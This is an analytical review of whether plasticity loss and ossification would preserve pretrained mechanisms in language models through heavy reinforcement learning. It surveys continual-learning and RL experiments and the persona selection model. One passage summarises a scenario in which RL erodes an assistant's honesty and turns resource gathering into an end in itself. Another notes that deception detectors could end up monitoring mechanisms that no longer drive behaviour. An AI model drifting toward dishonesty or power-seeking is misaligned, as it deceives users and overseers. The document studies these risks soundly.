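# Plasticity Loss and Ossification: Would They Make Pretrained Structure Survive Heavy Reinforcement Learning?

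## The argument that pretrained structure could outlast later training

Plasticity loss is the decline in a neural network's ability to learn new things as training continues. Ossification is a harsher outcome, in which a network trained on one kind of data and then on plenty of another kind ends up worse on the new data than an identical network trained on it from scratch. Most of the experiments behind these two ideas used networks far smaller than today's commercial systems. Still, if a language model also becomes harder to change during pretraining, what it learned then might survive all later training, including the very large amounts of reinforcement learning that developers have begun to apply.

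### How a language model comes about

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its computation depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and adjust them in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous corpus of web pages, books and computer code. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Predicting well takes much more than memorizing phrases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that begins a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue it correctly, the network needs something like the multiplication algorithm. To continue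 a story about two rivals for the same job, it needs some model of what each of them believes and wants.

Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any document and can serve as a rudimentary assistant. Developers then post-train it, usually in two parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts, a grader scores them (a test suite for code, an answer key for mathematics, or another model), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, describes this stage for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 as feedback on their solutions to difficult problems. Because nobody has to show the model how to get a good score, RL can, at least in principle, lead it to methods that no person ever wrote down.

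A network produces its behaviour through mechanisms, which are sets of features (patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as sarcasm or a French word) and the circuits that connect them. Much of what is known about AI systems concerns mechanisms that pretraining built. Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a great many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They suggest that auditors who want to find how a model represents deception can look at how it represents deceitful people in pretraining text, and that developers who want a better-behaved assistant can add stories about admirable AIs to that text.

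All of that advice assumes that the pretrained mechanisms still produce the final model's behavior. If RL had replaced them in a later model, even a carefully built deception detector might be monitoring a part of the network that no longer affects what the model does.

### Learning, retention and reuse

The inference from stiffness to survival runs together three questions about a network that has gone through a lot of training.

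- **Learning.** Can it still improve on new data, given a fixed training budget? This is plasticity.
- **Retention.** Can it still do what it used to do? The loss of earlier abilities during later training is forgetting, and a network can forget while learning perfectly well.
- **Reuse.** When it does something new, does the new behaviour run on old mechanisms? Call a "yes" here mechanism persistence.

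It is tempting to think that a network which can't learn must have kept its old abilities, and must be using its old mechanisms, because what else would it have? A network small enough to write out in full is enough to break that thought. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, and has one hidden unit and one output:

*h* = max(0, *wx* + *b*), *y* = *vh* + *c*

Suppose pretraining has set *w* = 1, *b* = 0, *v* = 2 and *c* = 0, so the network doubles its input. Now suppose later training, with steps that are too large, lowers *b* to −5. For every permitted input, *wx* + *b* then lies between −5 and −4, so *h* is always 0 and the output is always *c*.

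Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would change the error. With the unit stuck at zero, a small change in *w*, *b* or *v* changes nothing, so training can now adjust only *c*. If this network is then trained to learn 1 − *x* on evenly spread inputs, the best it can do is output 0.5 for every input.

This network is about as rigid as a network can be. It has also forgotten how to double, and its one remaining behaviour, a constant, owes nothing to the computation that pretraining built. (Two of its four weights, *w* and *v*, still have exactly their pretrained values. Someone who compared the weights before and after might report that half of the network had survived.)

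Large networks don't fail this cleanly, but the example shows where the argument goes wrong. Plasticity is the ability to *improve*, and a network can change and lose a great deal without improving at anything.

Pretrained structure could also survive without any loss of plasticity, because reusing old mechanisms may be the easiest way to fit the new data. For example, a base model has seen both good and bad code and can write either, but it often writes bad code because that is often the more probable continuation. Training it to write good code mostly makes it more likely to do something it could already do. Marks and his co-authors think that deep learning has a general bias of this sort, and compare it with the evolution of vertebrate forelimbs, which repeatedly adapted one ancestral set of bones instead of adding a new limb.

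Retention and reuse also don't always go together. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the line as though it were a field in a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would. The model had retained this behavior through a great deal of post-training, but retention isn't perfect. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had the model fill in the result. It assigned 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its base model stayed near 50% across many variants of the test.

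The same authors cite mixed evidence on whether post-training reuses pretrained structure. One experiment found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which fits the view that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. In another, small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch.

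### The argument, step by step

With the three questions apart, the argument for survival goes like this:

1. Long training on one kind of data lowers a network's plasticity, and pretraining is very long.
2. RL starts from the pretrained weights. A network with little plasticity left can't build substantially new mechanisms, however much RL it gets.
3. Whatever the model does after RL must therefore run on mechanisms from pretraining, some of them now stronger and others weaker.
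4. So what researchers learn about pretrained mechanisms will go on being true of models that have had far more RL than today's.

Experiments support the opening claim. Image classifiers and a simulated robot stopped learning new tasks after long training on earlier ones, and Hernandez and colleagues found ossification when they trained small text-pretrained models on Python code. These experiments don't settle whether pretraining on a huge, varied corpus has the same effect, because the networks mostly learned narrow tasks one after another or were small.

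The weaker step in the argument is from "can't improve" to "can't be rebuilt". The one-unit network could not improve, and a few bad updates had wrecked it anyway. RL keeps updating the weights for as long as developers run it, whether or not the model is getting better, and the definition of plasticity doesn't rule out updates that damage an old mechanism without building a new one. Showing that pretrained structure would persist requires the stronger claim that the weights, or at least the functions they compute, barely change. That claim concerns retention and reuse, which experimenters have to measure separately from plasticity.

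The opening claim also faces the objection that scale may restore plasticity. A larger network has more spare capacity, and Hernandez and colleagues saw ossification in small models. If the effect shrinks as networks grow, it would be weakest in the large systems that people want to draw conclusions about. Pretrained mechanisms could still persist in those systems, but the bias towards reuse would be the only remaining reason to expect it, because rigidity would no longer be one.

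A commercial result counts against extreme rigidity. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) that it had scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model and that the model's coding ability kept climbing on an internal benchmark, with the largest gains on hard tasks. The size of the gain deserves some caution because the benchmark is Cursor's own and the announcement is a product launch. Still, a network that had become rigid in pretraining would not keep improving like this. The result doesn't show whether a less thoroughly pretrained network would have improved faster, which is the comparison that matters for plasticity loss. The ossification test compares the pretrained network with one trained from scratch, and it looks infeasible here. A network with random weights would write noise, which almost never passes a test suite,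 so RL on coding tasks would have almost nothing to reinforce.

### Who expects what

In the short version of *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that this will last. Pretraining teaches a network to simulate personas, so longer and more intensive post-training might produce less persona-like systems, and post-training grew a lot during 2025.

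The longer paper gives two reasons to expect personas to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. The first is that post-training teaches little that is fundamentally new. Marks and colleagues expect this reason to weaken, because post-training on a massive scale gives a network chances to learn new kinds of goal-directed behaviour from scratch and makes it less like its base model in general. The second is the bias towards reuse. They find its future unclear, but think it might hold until developers train models on tasks that no human-like character could plausibly do, such as running hundreds of factories at once. Their intuition is that the persona model did not become a worse guide during 2025, and they think it could plausibly stay as useful as it is or become much less useful. Neither reason depends on a network having lost its ability to learn, so evidence of plasticity loss would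 give them additional support if it held up at scale.

They also raise a problem with their own evidence. Tools that split a base model's internal activity into readable features usually work on the post-trained model too, and in one comparison fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained version. But the features that carry over from pretraining may be the ones easiest for people to interpret, so studying interpretable features could make reuse look more common than it is.

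Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects RL to distort the existing persona. In the scenario, pretraining gives a model flexible circuitry for simulating authors, early post-training sets that circuitry to simulate a helpful and honest assistant, and heavy training on long tasks then distorts that assistant. Its concept of "honest" shifts until it no longer gets in the way, and aims that began as means to being helpful, such as gathering information or resources, become ends in themselves. In a forum exchange about the persona model, Kokotajlo confirmed, when asked, that he meant a descendant of the Assistant would remain but look less and less like any character in the pretraining data, much as a bat's wing and a whale's flipper descend from the same limb.

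Kokotajlo's picture does not fit a yes-or-no version of the reuse question. In it, the later mechanism develops from the pretrained one, but an auditor who knew only the pretrained form would misread the later one. The safety uses of the argument require the mechanism's function to persist, which descent from the pretrained mechanism does not guarantee.

Other forum writers put their weight on how post-training has behaved so far. One holds that it has been really bad at changing a model's internals, and has mostly wrapped something around them and made the model more reliable. Someone replied with a proposal: if that's true, developers could perhaps freeze the inner weights before post-training and lose little performance, which could make the model much easier to interpret. (It would also be a decent experiment. A large loss would mean that post-training had been using its freedom to change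 those weights.)

Another writer thinks the drift away from pretraining is already visible. He says the quality of an answer used to depend heavily on the exact wording of the request and now depends on it much less, as he would expect from RL. Others reasonably replied that a model can stop behaving like a base model and still be enacting a character, and that one that copes with a clumsily worded request is arguably behaving more like a person than before. A change in behaviour is weak evidence about mechanisms in either direction.

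### How much of training is reinforcement learning

The claim that post-training has been bad at changing internals rests on a period when there was very little post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times more computation in pretraining than in post-training. It illustrates this for GPT-4.5 with round figures of $200 million and $2 million. If post-training was about 1% of the effort, we should expect the internals to stay mostly the same, and the fact that they did is almost no evidence of whether they could have changed.

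The proportion began to change after new techniques for reasoning models appeared around September 2024. In 2025 The Decoder, a news site, reported Epoch AI's estimates that the reasoning phase of a model's training typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while the whole training run of xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶. By these estimates, the reasoning phase would be 1% or less of a very large run, though the two figures come from different models, and "reasoning training" sometimes includes SFT as well as RL. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. Epoch AI doubted that such growth could continue for much more than a year.

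The figures for 2026 come from developers, mostly Cursor. Cursor says that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model, which makes it more than half of the total. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 and built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". That figure combines RL with other training, which presumably included something like the long stage of further next-token prediction on code that Cursor used for its previous model on the same base.

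These are unaudited statements about specialised coding models, and a ratio doesn't show absolute size. Post-training overtakes pretraining much more easily when the base model was cheap to train. Most accounts of the largest laboratories come from outsiders. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who are chip and AI industry analysts, describe the laboratories as intent on scaling compute for RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) calls the available data on RL scaling thin and says that RL was still a small fraction of training cost at the time of o1 and o3.

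RL's share of computation can also be smaller than its share of spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15 to 35% of their peak speed during pretraining and SFT, and at 5 to 20% during RL (1 to 10% in their appendix). If the speeds were 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, a developer that spent equal money on the two would have done about 29% of its arithmetic in RL.

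RL's share of training compute overstates how much pressure RL has put on the weights, because much of that compute goes into generating attempts to be scored and only the rest into updating the network. Two developers could therefore report the same RL share even though their pretrained mechanisms had been under quite different amounts of pressure.

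## Image classifiers and a simulated robot that stopped learning new tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) at the University of Alberta provide the best evidence that long training makes a network hard to teach. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, they trained networks on long series of tasks and checked whether the networks still learned new ones as well as they had at the start. A convincing test takes a thousand to ten thousand times the computation of a single training run, so they used small networks rather than large language models.

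### Two image problems and a walking ant

The first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers took 1,000 kinds of object, with 700 pictures of each, and had the network learn to tell two kinds apart in each task, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. On each task the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures and then classified 200 pictures it had not seen. Before the next task, the researchers reset only the final layer to zero. Because the pairs all come from one pool, later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a steady fall in accuracy has to come from changes in the network.

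The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, where guessing would get 50%. That is about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values, so by then the deep network's hidden layers were adding almost nothing to its accuracy. The linear network is a steady baseline because resetting its final layer resets all of it. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, also proved under standard assumptions that a linear model doesn't lose its ability to train. Its error on each task has a single lowest point, and with enough steps gradient descent gets close to that point from wherever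 the last task left the weights.

The second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. An 18-layer network started with five classes and received five more at a time, with 200 passes through the data after each addition. The pictures from the old classes stayed in the training set, so forgetting could not explain a bad result. At each stage the researchers also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The network trained in stages did better than the new ones up to 40 classes, then fell behind. With all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower, a drop that Dohare and colleagues compare to the effect of removing a major technique such as batch normalisation. The early advantage matters as much as the late deficit, because it shows that a few rounds of earlier learning helped.

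The third experiment used reinforcement learning on a simulated four-legged "ant" that earns reward mainly for moving forwards. The ant learned with PPO, an algorithm developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. Every 2 million time steps the researchers changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor, so that it had to relearn how to walk. PPO did well until the first change and then performed worse and worse.

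They then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop these experiments at around 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the collapse. Dohare and colleagues point out that the ant forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't learn one again. Like the one-unit network, the ant's network had become rigid without keeping what it had learned.

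### Continual backpropagation

Ordinary training starts from small random weights and then only ever adjusts them. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, goes on supplying small amounts of fresh randomness. After each ordinary weight update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score *u* for each unit. If *h* is the unit's output and *S* is the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights, the new score is 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × *S*. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if later layers barely listen to it.
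2. It adds one to each unit's age. Units below a set age are exempt from replacement.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of eligible units to a running count. When the count passes one, it replaces the unit with the lowest score.
4. The replacement gets new random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and a score and age of zero.

A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. The zero weights also give it a usefulness of zero, so without the age limit it would be the next unit replaced. Replacement is slow. In the CIFAR-100 network, the fraction of units replaced at each update was 1 in 100,000, so about one unit was replaced every 200 updates in the last hidden layer, which had 512 units.

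With this change, the CIFAR-100 network no longer fell behind a fresh one and reached 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes. Over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, the method beat the others tested. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than that of a network fully reset for each task, but on the 5,000th task it reached that level in 10 passes through the data, against about 125 for the reset network. It was therefore still using what it had learned before. The ant with constant friction kept improving for the whole run when the researchers combined the method with a little L2 regularisation, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero.

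Because the method ran from the start of training, these results show that it prevents plasticity loss, but not that it can rescue a network that has already lost the ability to learn. It also does nothing about forgetting, as its inventors say, because the score depends only on current data. A unit that was vital to an old task but has no role in the current one gets a low score and may be replaced. If a developer used this method during long RL on a language model, I would expect it to remove pretrained mechanisms that the RL tasks don't use.

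### What changes inside the network

To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that needed less computation. They trained the network on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in the same way in every picture. Each new task used a different scramble, for up to 800 tasks. As accuracy fell, three things changed in the network.

- **Dead units.** More and more units output zero for every picture, as the unit in the one-unit network did once its *b* had dropped to −5. At one learning rate up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, the most common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the figure levelled off at around 60%.
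- **Falling rank.** Units came to duplicate one another. The measure is effective rank, which is exp(−Σ *p* log *p*), where the *p*s are the strengths of the independent directions in a layer's activity, scaled to add up to one. Four equally strong directions give a rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and three others have 1% each, the rank is about 1.2.
- **Growing weights.** The average size of the weights rose steadily.

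A fourth candidate is sharper curvature. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the error, and curvature is how fast the slope changes. In a simple bowl with curvature λ, gradient descent overshoots further on every step once the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, so a learning rate that works on a gentle surface can fail on a sharp one. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) started two copies of a network from the same weights, then trained one and moved the other in random directions by steps of the same length. Curvature rose in both, but its largest values rose much faster in the trained copy.

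Lyle and colleagues also tested the other explanations on 128 small agents whose game was to classify pictures. Every 5,000 steps, they measured plasticity by giving a copy of the agent's network 2,000 steps to fit random functions. Larger weights were correlated with more plasticity loss when the pictures came from CIFAR-10, but with slightly less when they were handwritten digits. The correlations of plasticity loss with feature rank and inactive units also changed sign between versions of the game. The researchers concluded that none of these quantities could be the cause.

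That conclusion was premature, as Lyle, Zheng and colleagues explain in their next paper, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024). When all of a network's units have saturated, no gradient gets through, so its weights stop growing. The networks that learn worst can therefore have weights of moderate size, even if weight growth does damage in other networks. Conversely, in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), a linear network kept learning while its weights grew seemingly without limit. According to the 2024 paper, plasticity loss has several independent causes, so fixing one does not stop the others.

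Two of those causes were new. The first is that a unit can become linear, which happens to a max(0, ·) unit if its input is always positive. It still passes gradients, but a network full of such units can compute little more than a linear network can. The second is the size of the targets. When Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict numbers with a large constant added, the networks were slower to fit new numbers afterwards, even though the original task had never changed.

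The remedy that worked best across their classification tests combined layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity to mean 0 and variance 1, with L2 regularisation. With both in place, accuracy tended to rise over 20 successive tasks. Dohare and colleagues, by contrast, found that normalisation made the problem worse on the scrambled digits, and concluded that lasting plasticity needs a source of randomness. But they used a different kind of normalisation and tested it without L2 regularisation. Their own ImageNet network also kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks with L2 regularisation alone, so the need for randomness looks less general than they suggest.

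### Why larger weights learn more slowly

For layers with normalisation, the effect of weight growth follows from a short calculation. Let *w* be all the weights feeding such a layer and *L*(*w*) the network's error. Multiplying *w* by a positive number *c* multiplies the layer's activity by *c*, and normalisation then divides it out again. So, leaving aside offsets and small constants,

*L*(*cw*) = *L*(*w*).

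Differentiate both sides with respect to *w*. The chain rule brings out a factor of *c* on the left:

*c* ∇*L*(*cw*) = ∇*L*(*w*), and therefore ∇*L*(*cw*) = ∇*L*(*w*)/*c*.

The layer's output depends only on the direction of *w*, so an update changes the output only by turning *w*. A sideways step of length *s* turns *w* through an angle of about *s*/‖*w*‖. When *w* is *c* times longer, its gradient is *c* times smaller, so under plain gradient descent the step is *c* times shorter and the angle shrinks by a factor of *c*². Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Once that measure has caught up, it cancels the effect of the smaller gradient, and the angle shrinks by a factor of only about *c*.

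If *c* = 3, an update that used to turn the weights by 0.9 degrees turns them by 0.1 degrees under gradient descent and by about 0.3 under Adam. The network's outputs are exactly the same as before.

Gradient descent also makes *w* longer, because changing its length doesn't change the error. The gradient is therefore always at right angles to *w*, and by Pythagoras every step lengthens *w* a little unless something like L2 regularisation shrinks it.

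Without normalisation, larger weights can instead lead to larger gradients. In the one-unit network, where *y* = *vh* + *c*, the gradient for *w* is proportional to *v*, so tripling *v* triples it for the same error in the output. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes this effect and the unstable training that comes with it. Lyle and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained networks on repeatedly reshuffled labels for 15 million steps. Networks with normalisation got gradually worse at new tasks as their weights grew. In networks without it, the weights grew quickly and then levelled off as units saturated.

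### Which causes would hold a mechanism in place

Dead units come closest to locking weights in place, because their incoming weights stay frozen unless their inputs shift. But as in the one-unit network, the frozen weights no longer affect the output. The working units can still change, and with fewer of them available, a new task may have to overwrite more of what the network learned from old tasks.

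As rank falls, training on a new task has to start from the few directions the network still has, which creates some pressure to reuse old features. Later training can still alter those directions.

Sharp curvature may even harm old abilities. It means a small change in the weights can change the output a lot, so continued updates could ruin an existing function even if they fail to improve on it.

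Weight growth in normalised layers is the only cause that would protect working mechanisms, because it slows both damage and improvement. But it protects all of them equally and is easy to undo. When *c* = 3, a developer can restore the old speed by multiplying the learning rate by 9 under gradient descent, or by 3 under Adam. Dividing the weights by 3 also restores it, without changing any outputs. Developers choose a learning rate for RL anyway, so weight growth is a weak reason to expect pretrained structure to last.

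The learning curves support the same conclusion. When Lyle and colleagues gave their copied networks a new function to fit, the copies taken later in training improved more slowly but did not get stuck at a worse level. The 2024 paper adds that plasticity loss need not be permanent, since a network can in principle pass through a bad region and leave it. A network that learns slowly will eventually change if training is long enough, and heavy RL involves long training.

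### Gradual and abrupt change

Nearly all of these experiments switch tasks abruptly, and the switch itself causes some of the damage. With the Adam optimizer, it can make the network take oversized steps. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, each new value gets a weight of 10% in the first average and only 0.1% in the second. If a network has mastered its task, its gradients are close to zero. If a new task then makes every gradient equal to *G*, after ten steps the numerator has reached 0.65*G* and the denominator only 0.10*G*, so the steps are about 6.5 times the normal size. Lyle and colleagues found that such a switch left most units dead in a small network that had memorised random labels for pictures of digits. Dohare and colleagues gave both averages the same 1% rate, which keeps the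 ratio at or below one, and the ant did much better, though it still declined. The networks in these cases lost plasticity because their weights had changed too much too quickly.

Lyle and colleagues varied how abruptly the labels changed. They trained networks on random labels for CIFAR-10 pictures and replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, making smaller replacements more often so that the total amount of change was the same. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm, but at 10% the decline was already much faster.

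Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended one task into the next in small steps, either by interpolating the inputs or labels or by mixing in a growing share of examples from the new task. Across four benchmarks, two of them text-generation problems, plasticity loss depended closely on how abruptly the task changed and was substantially smaller when the change was gradual. Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the low point of the error surface only slightly, so training can follow it, whereas a sudden change can leave the weights in a poor spot on a new surface. Their proof assumes that each small change warps the old surface only a little, so an equally good solution always lies nearby. That assumption is reasonable for reshuffled labels but less obviously so for a task that needs a new skill.

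Their method also shows that a network can keep its ability to learn by gradually forgetting what it knew. For random labels, the blend first fades the old labels into a uniform guess over all classes and then fades in the new ones. At the halfway point the training target is the same for every picture, so a network that fits it has completely forgotten the old task.

Dohare and colleagues found a contrary result in a small regression problem where the inputs changed one bit at a time. Networks with each of the six activation functions they tried got worse, and some ended up no better than a linear model. This is limited evidence about large networks, because the learner had only five hidden units and the target function had 100, so the learner could never settle on a good solution. In their scrambled-digits experiment, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, but even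 those with 10,000 lost some over 150 tasks.

Pretraining on a shuffled corpus looks more like one huge, varied task than like 2,000 unrelated ones, so it is a poor match for the conditions that did the most harm in these experiments. Dohare and colleagues expect little benefit from their method when a developer pretrains a network and then fine-tunes it, because plasticity loss builds up over many tasks and this involves only a few. RL is a better match, since the model's own changing behaviour keeps changing its data, and the ant's performance did collapse even with constant friction. However, that ant's networks had two hidden layers of 256 units each, and its optimiser used settings that produce oversized steps.

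### Predicting the loss

Developers could check a pretrained model before starting RL if some measurement showed that it had become hard to train. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove that two popular candidates, the effective rank of a network's features and the rank of its neural tangent kernel, can fail completely. They construct a small network whose features have an effective rank of *n* − 2 on *n* inputs (98 for 100 inputs), which would normally suggest that it can still learn well. They then choose a task whose error lies entirely in a direction that those features can't express, so the gradient is exactly zero and the network never improves at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random weights removes almost all of the error in one step, with high probability. The rank of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix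 that records how similar the weight gradients are for different inputs, is just as misleading in this example.

Wang and colleagues describe the example as stylised, and a real network is unlikely to reach that state, but it shows what the measurements leave out. Both ranks depend on the network and the inputs but not on the labels, although the same network might learn one task on those inputs easily and another not at all. The replacement Wang and colleagues propose, optimization readiness, uses the labels. It multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability, meaning how well gradients from different batches of examples agree. They prove that the result gives a lower bound on the improvement from a single training step if the error surface is smooth enough. On the scrambled digits and the regression problem, it was more accurate than the earlier measures at ranking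 saved versions of a network by how well they would learn, even with 1% of the validation data.

So far the evidence comes from those two small testbeds, and a guarantee about one step is not enough to predict the effect of months of RL. The dependence on the task is likely to carry over to larger models, though. A pretrained model could be almost unable to learn one kind of RL problem but learn another quickly, so no single number would describe how rigid it is.

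## Game and control agents that learn worse as training goes on

An RL agent's task keeps changing as the agent learns, even in a game with fixed rules, because the agent's own behaviour produces its training data. A beginner at a maze game sees the first corridor thousands of times. Once it gets through the first door, its network receives pictures of rooms unlike anything in its earlier data, and a score that used to be good is now poor.

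Many agents add a second kind of change by learning from their own predictions. They train a value network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, training pulls that estimate towards a target:

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s*′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions *a*′. The factor γ is slightly below one, so later rewards count for less. Suppose *r* = 0, γ = 0.99 and the network's best estimate for the next situation is 10. The target is then 9.9. If later updates raise the estimate to 12, the target for exactly the same event becomes 11.88. (Usually a slightly older copy of the network computes the target, which slows the movement but doesn't stop it.)

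These agents usually store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can weaken learning from new experience. Suppose training has found the best fit to the buffer, so the gradient there is zero, and the *k*th episode is then added. That episode makes up 1/*k* of the enlarged buffer. If the targets stay fixed, the gradient is only 1/*k* of what the new episode alone would give, which is 0.1% by the thousandth episode. This is an idealised case, since real training never finds the exact best fit and many Atari agents keep only their last million frames. The problem is also as much about how experience is weighted as about how rigid the network is, and the proposed remedy is to sample recent experience more often.

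### Early experience that does lasting damage

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early data in a way that damages the rest of learning. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with SAC, an algorithm that learns a value network and a policy (the rule for choosing actions) from a replay buffer. In an extreme test, they collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before resuming normal training. After almost a million further steps of experience, the robot still hadn't recovered.

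That setup is unrealistic, but SAC also failed with nine updates per step instead of the usual one. In this milder case, the researchers gave the failed agent's stored experience to a new network with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. So the data were good enough, but the old network couldn't learn from them.

Their fix is to reset the last few layers periodically and keep the replay buffer. For SAC, whose networks are small, they reset every layer once every 200,000 steps. This raised SAC's typical score on a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the final layer of another agent, SPR, raised its score from 0.380 to 0.478. The benefit grew with the number of updates per step, and at 32 updates resets more than doubled SAC's score. Resets helped little on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, where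 the agent had no trouble without them.

Resets work because the network can relearn from the replay buffer, and when Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer as well, performance suffered badly. These experiments measured scores, and a low score after heavy early training doesn't show that the agent's early behaviour survives, though the name "primacy bias" might suggest it does.

### Neurons that go quiet and stay quiet

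In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found a more specific symptom, dormant neurons. They score each neuron by dividing its average absolute activity by the average for its layer, and call it dormant if the score is at or below a threshold τ. If four neurons in a layer have average absolute activities of 5, 2.9, 0.1 and 0, the layer average is 2 and the scores are 2.5, 1.45, 0.05 and 0. With τ = 0.1 the last two neurons are dormant, and with τ = 0 only the last one is.

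In DQN, a standard Atari agent that learns from the target above, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. The researchers tested whether changing inputs or changing targets caused this. The share still rose when DQN trained on a fixed set of recorded games, so new inputs were not the main cause. It fell when the researchers also replaced the targets with fixed random ones. In an image classifier, the share also fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, and it jumped each time the researchers reshuffled them.

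A network with many dormant neurons was worse than a randomly initialised one at learning to imitate a good player. But when Sokar and colleagues deleted dormant neurons during training, the agent played just as well as before, so its skill was all in the active neurons.

The proposed remedy, ReDo, periodically recycles dormant neurons, much as continual backpropagation replaces its least useful units. Across 17 Atari games, it prevented the collapse in performance that otherwise came with more updates per step. Recycling the most active neurons or random ones instead ruined the agent's performance.

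### Returning to a game after playing others

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested learning and memory in the same experiment. They trained Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN, on five Atari games in a fixed order, with 20 million frames on each, then repeated the cycle without ever resetting the network. On most games, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a worse score at each return, and eventually it sometimes didn't improve at all. Their charts compare it with an agent that starts afresh on every visit, but that agent's line is a copy of Rainbow's first-visit curve, not a separate run. This is reasonable, but it makes the line look smoother than a real agent's would.

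The network had nearly stopped learning. During the cycling agent's tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as during the first, compared with 75% for an agent that played only Alien. The cycling agent's error was still large, but its gradients had shrunk almost to zero, and fewer than 1% of the units in its last hidden layers were active.

This is close to the rigidity that the survival argument needs, but the agent had kept none of its skill. Each time it came back to a game, it had to learn it again. (The weight measurements cover only the time spent on Alien, so they don't show how far the other games moved the weights in between.)

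The researchers then replaced the usual max(0, *x*) unit with CReLU, which uses the pair max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*) so that one of the two is active unless *x* is exactly zero. With CReLU, the agent matched or beat its first-visit scores every time it returned to a game. It still forgot each game while training on the others, as it had with the usual units, so neither losing plasticity nor keeping it improved retention.

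The agent's loss of plasticity also depended on how different the tasks were. When the researchers cycled through modes of a single game, the agent showed a clear decline in Breakout but in only one mode of Space Invaders. In Freeway, it recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and passed its earlier scores.

### PPO, the closest relative of RL on language models

PPO trains a policy directly. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes a few passes over it, and throws it away. It also trains a value network, mainly to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. To keep the policy from changing too much at once, PPO tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. With the common setting of 0.2, an example stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio rises above 1.2 for a good action or falls below 0.8 for a bad one.

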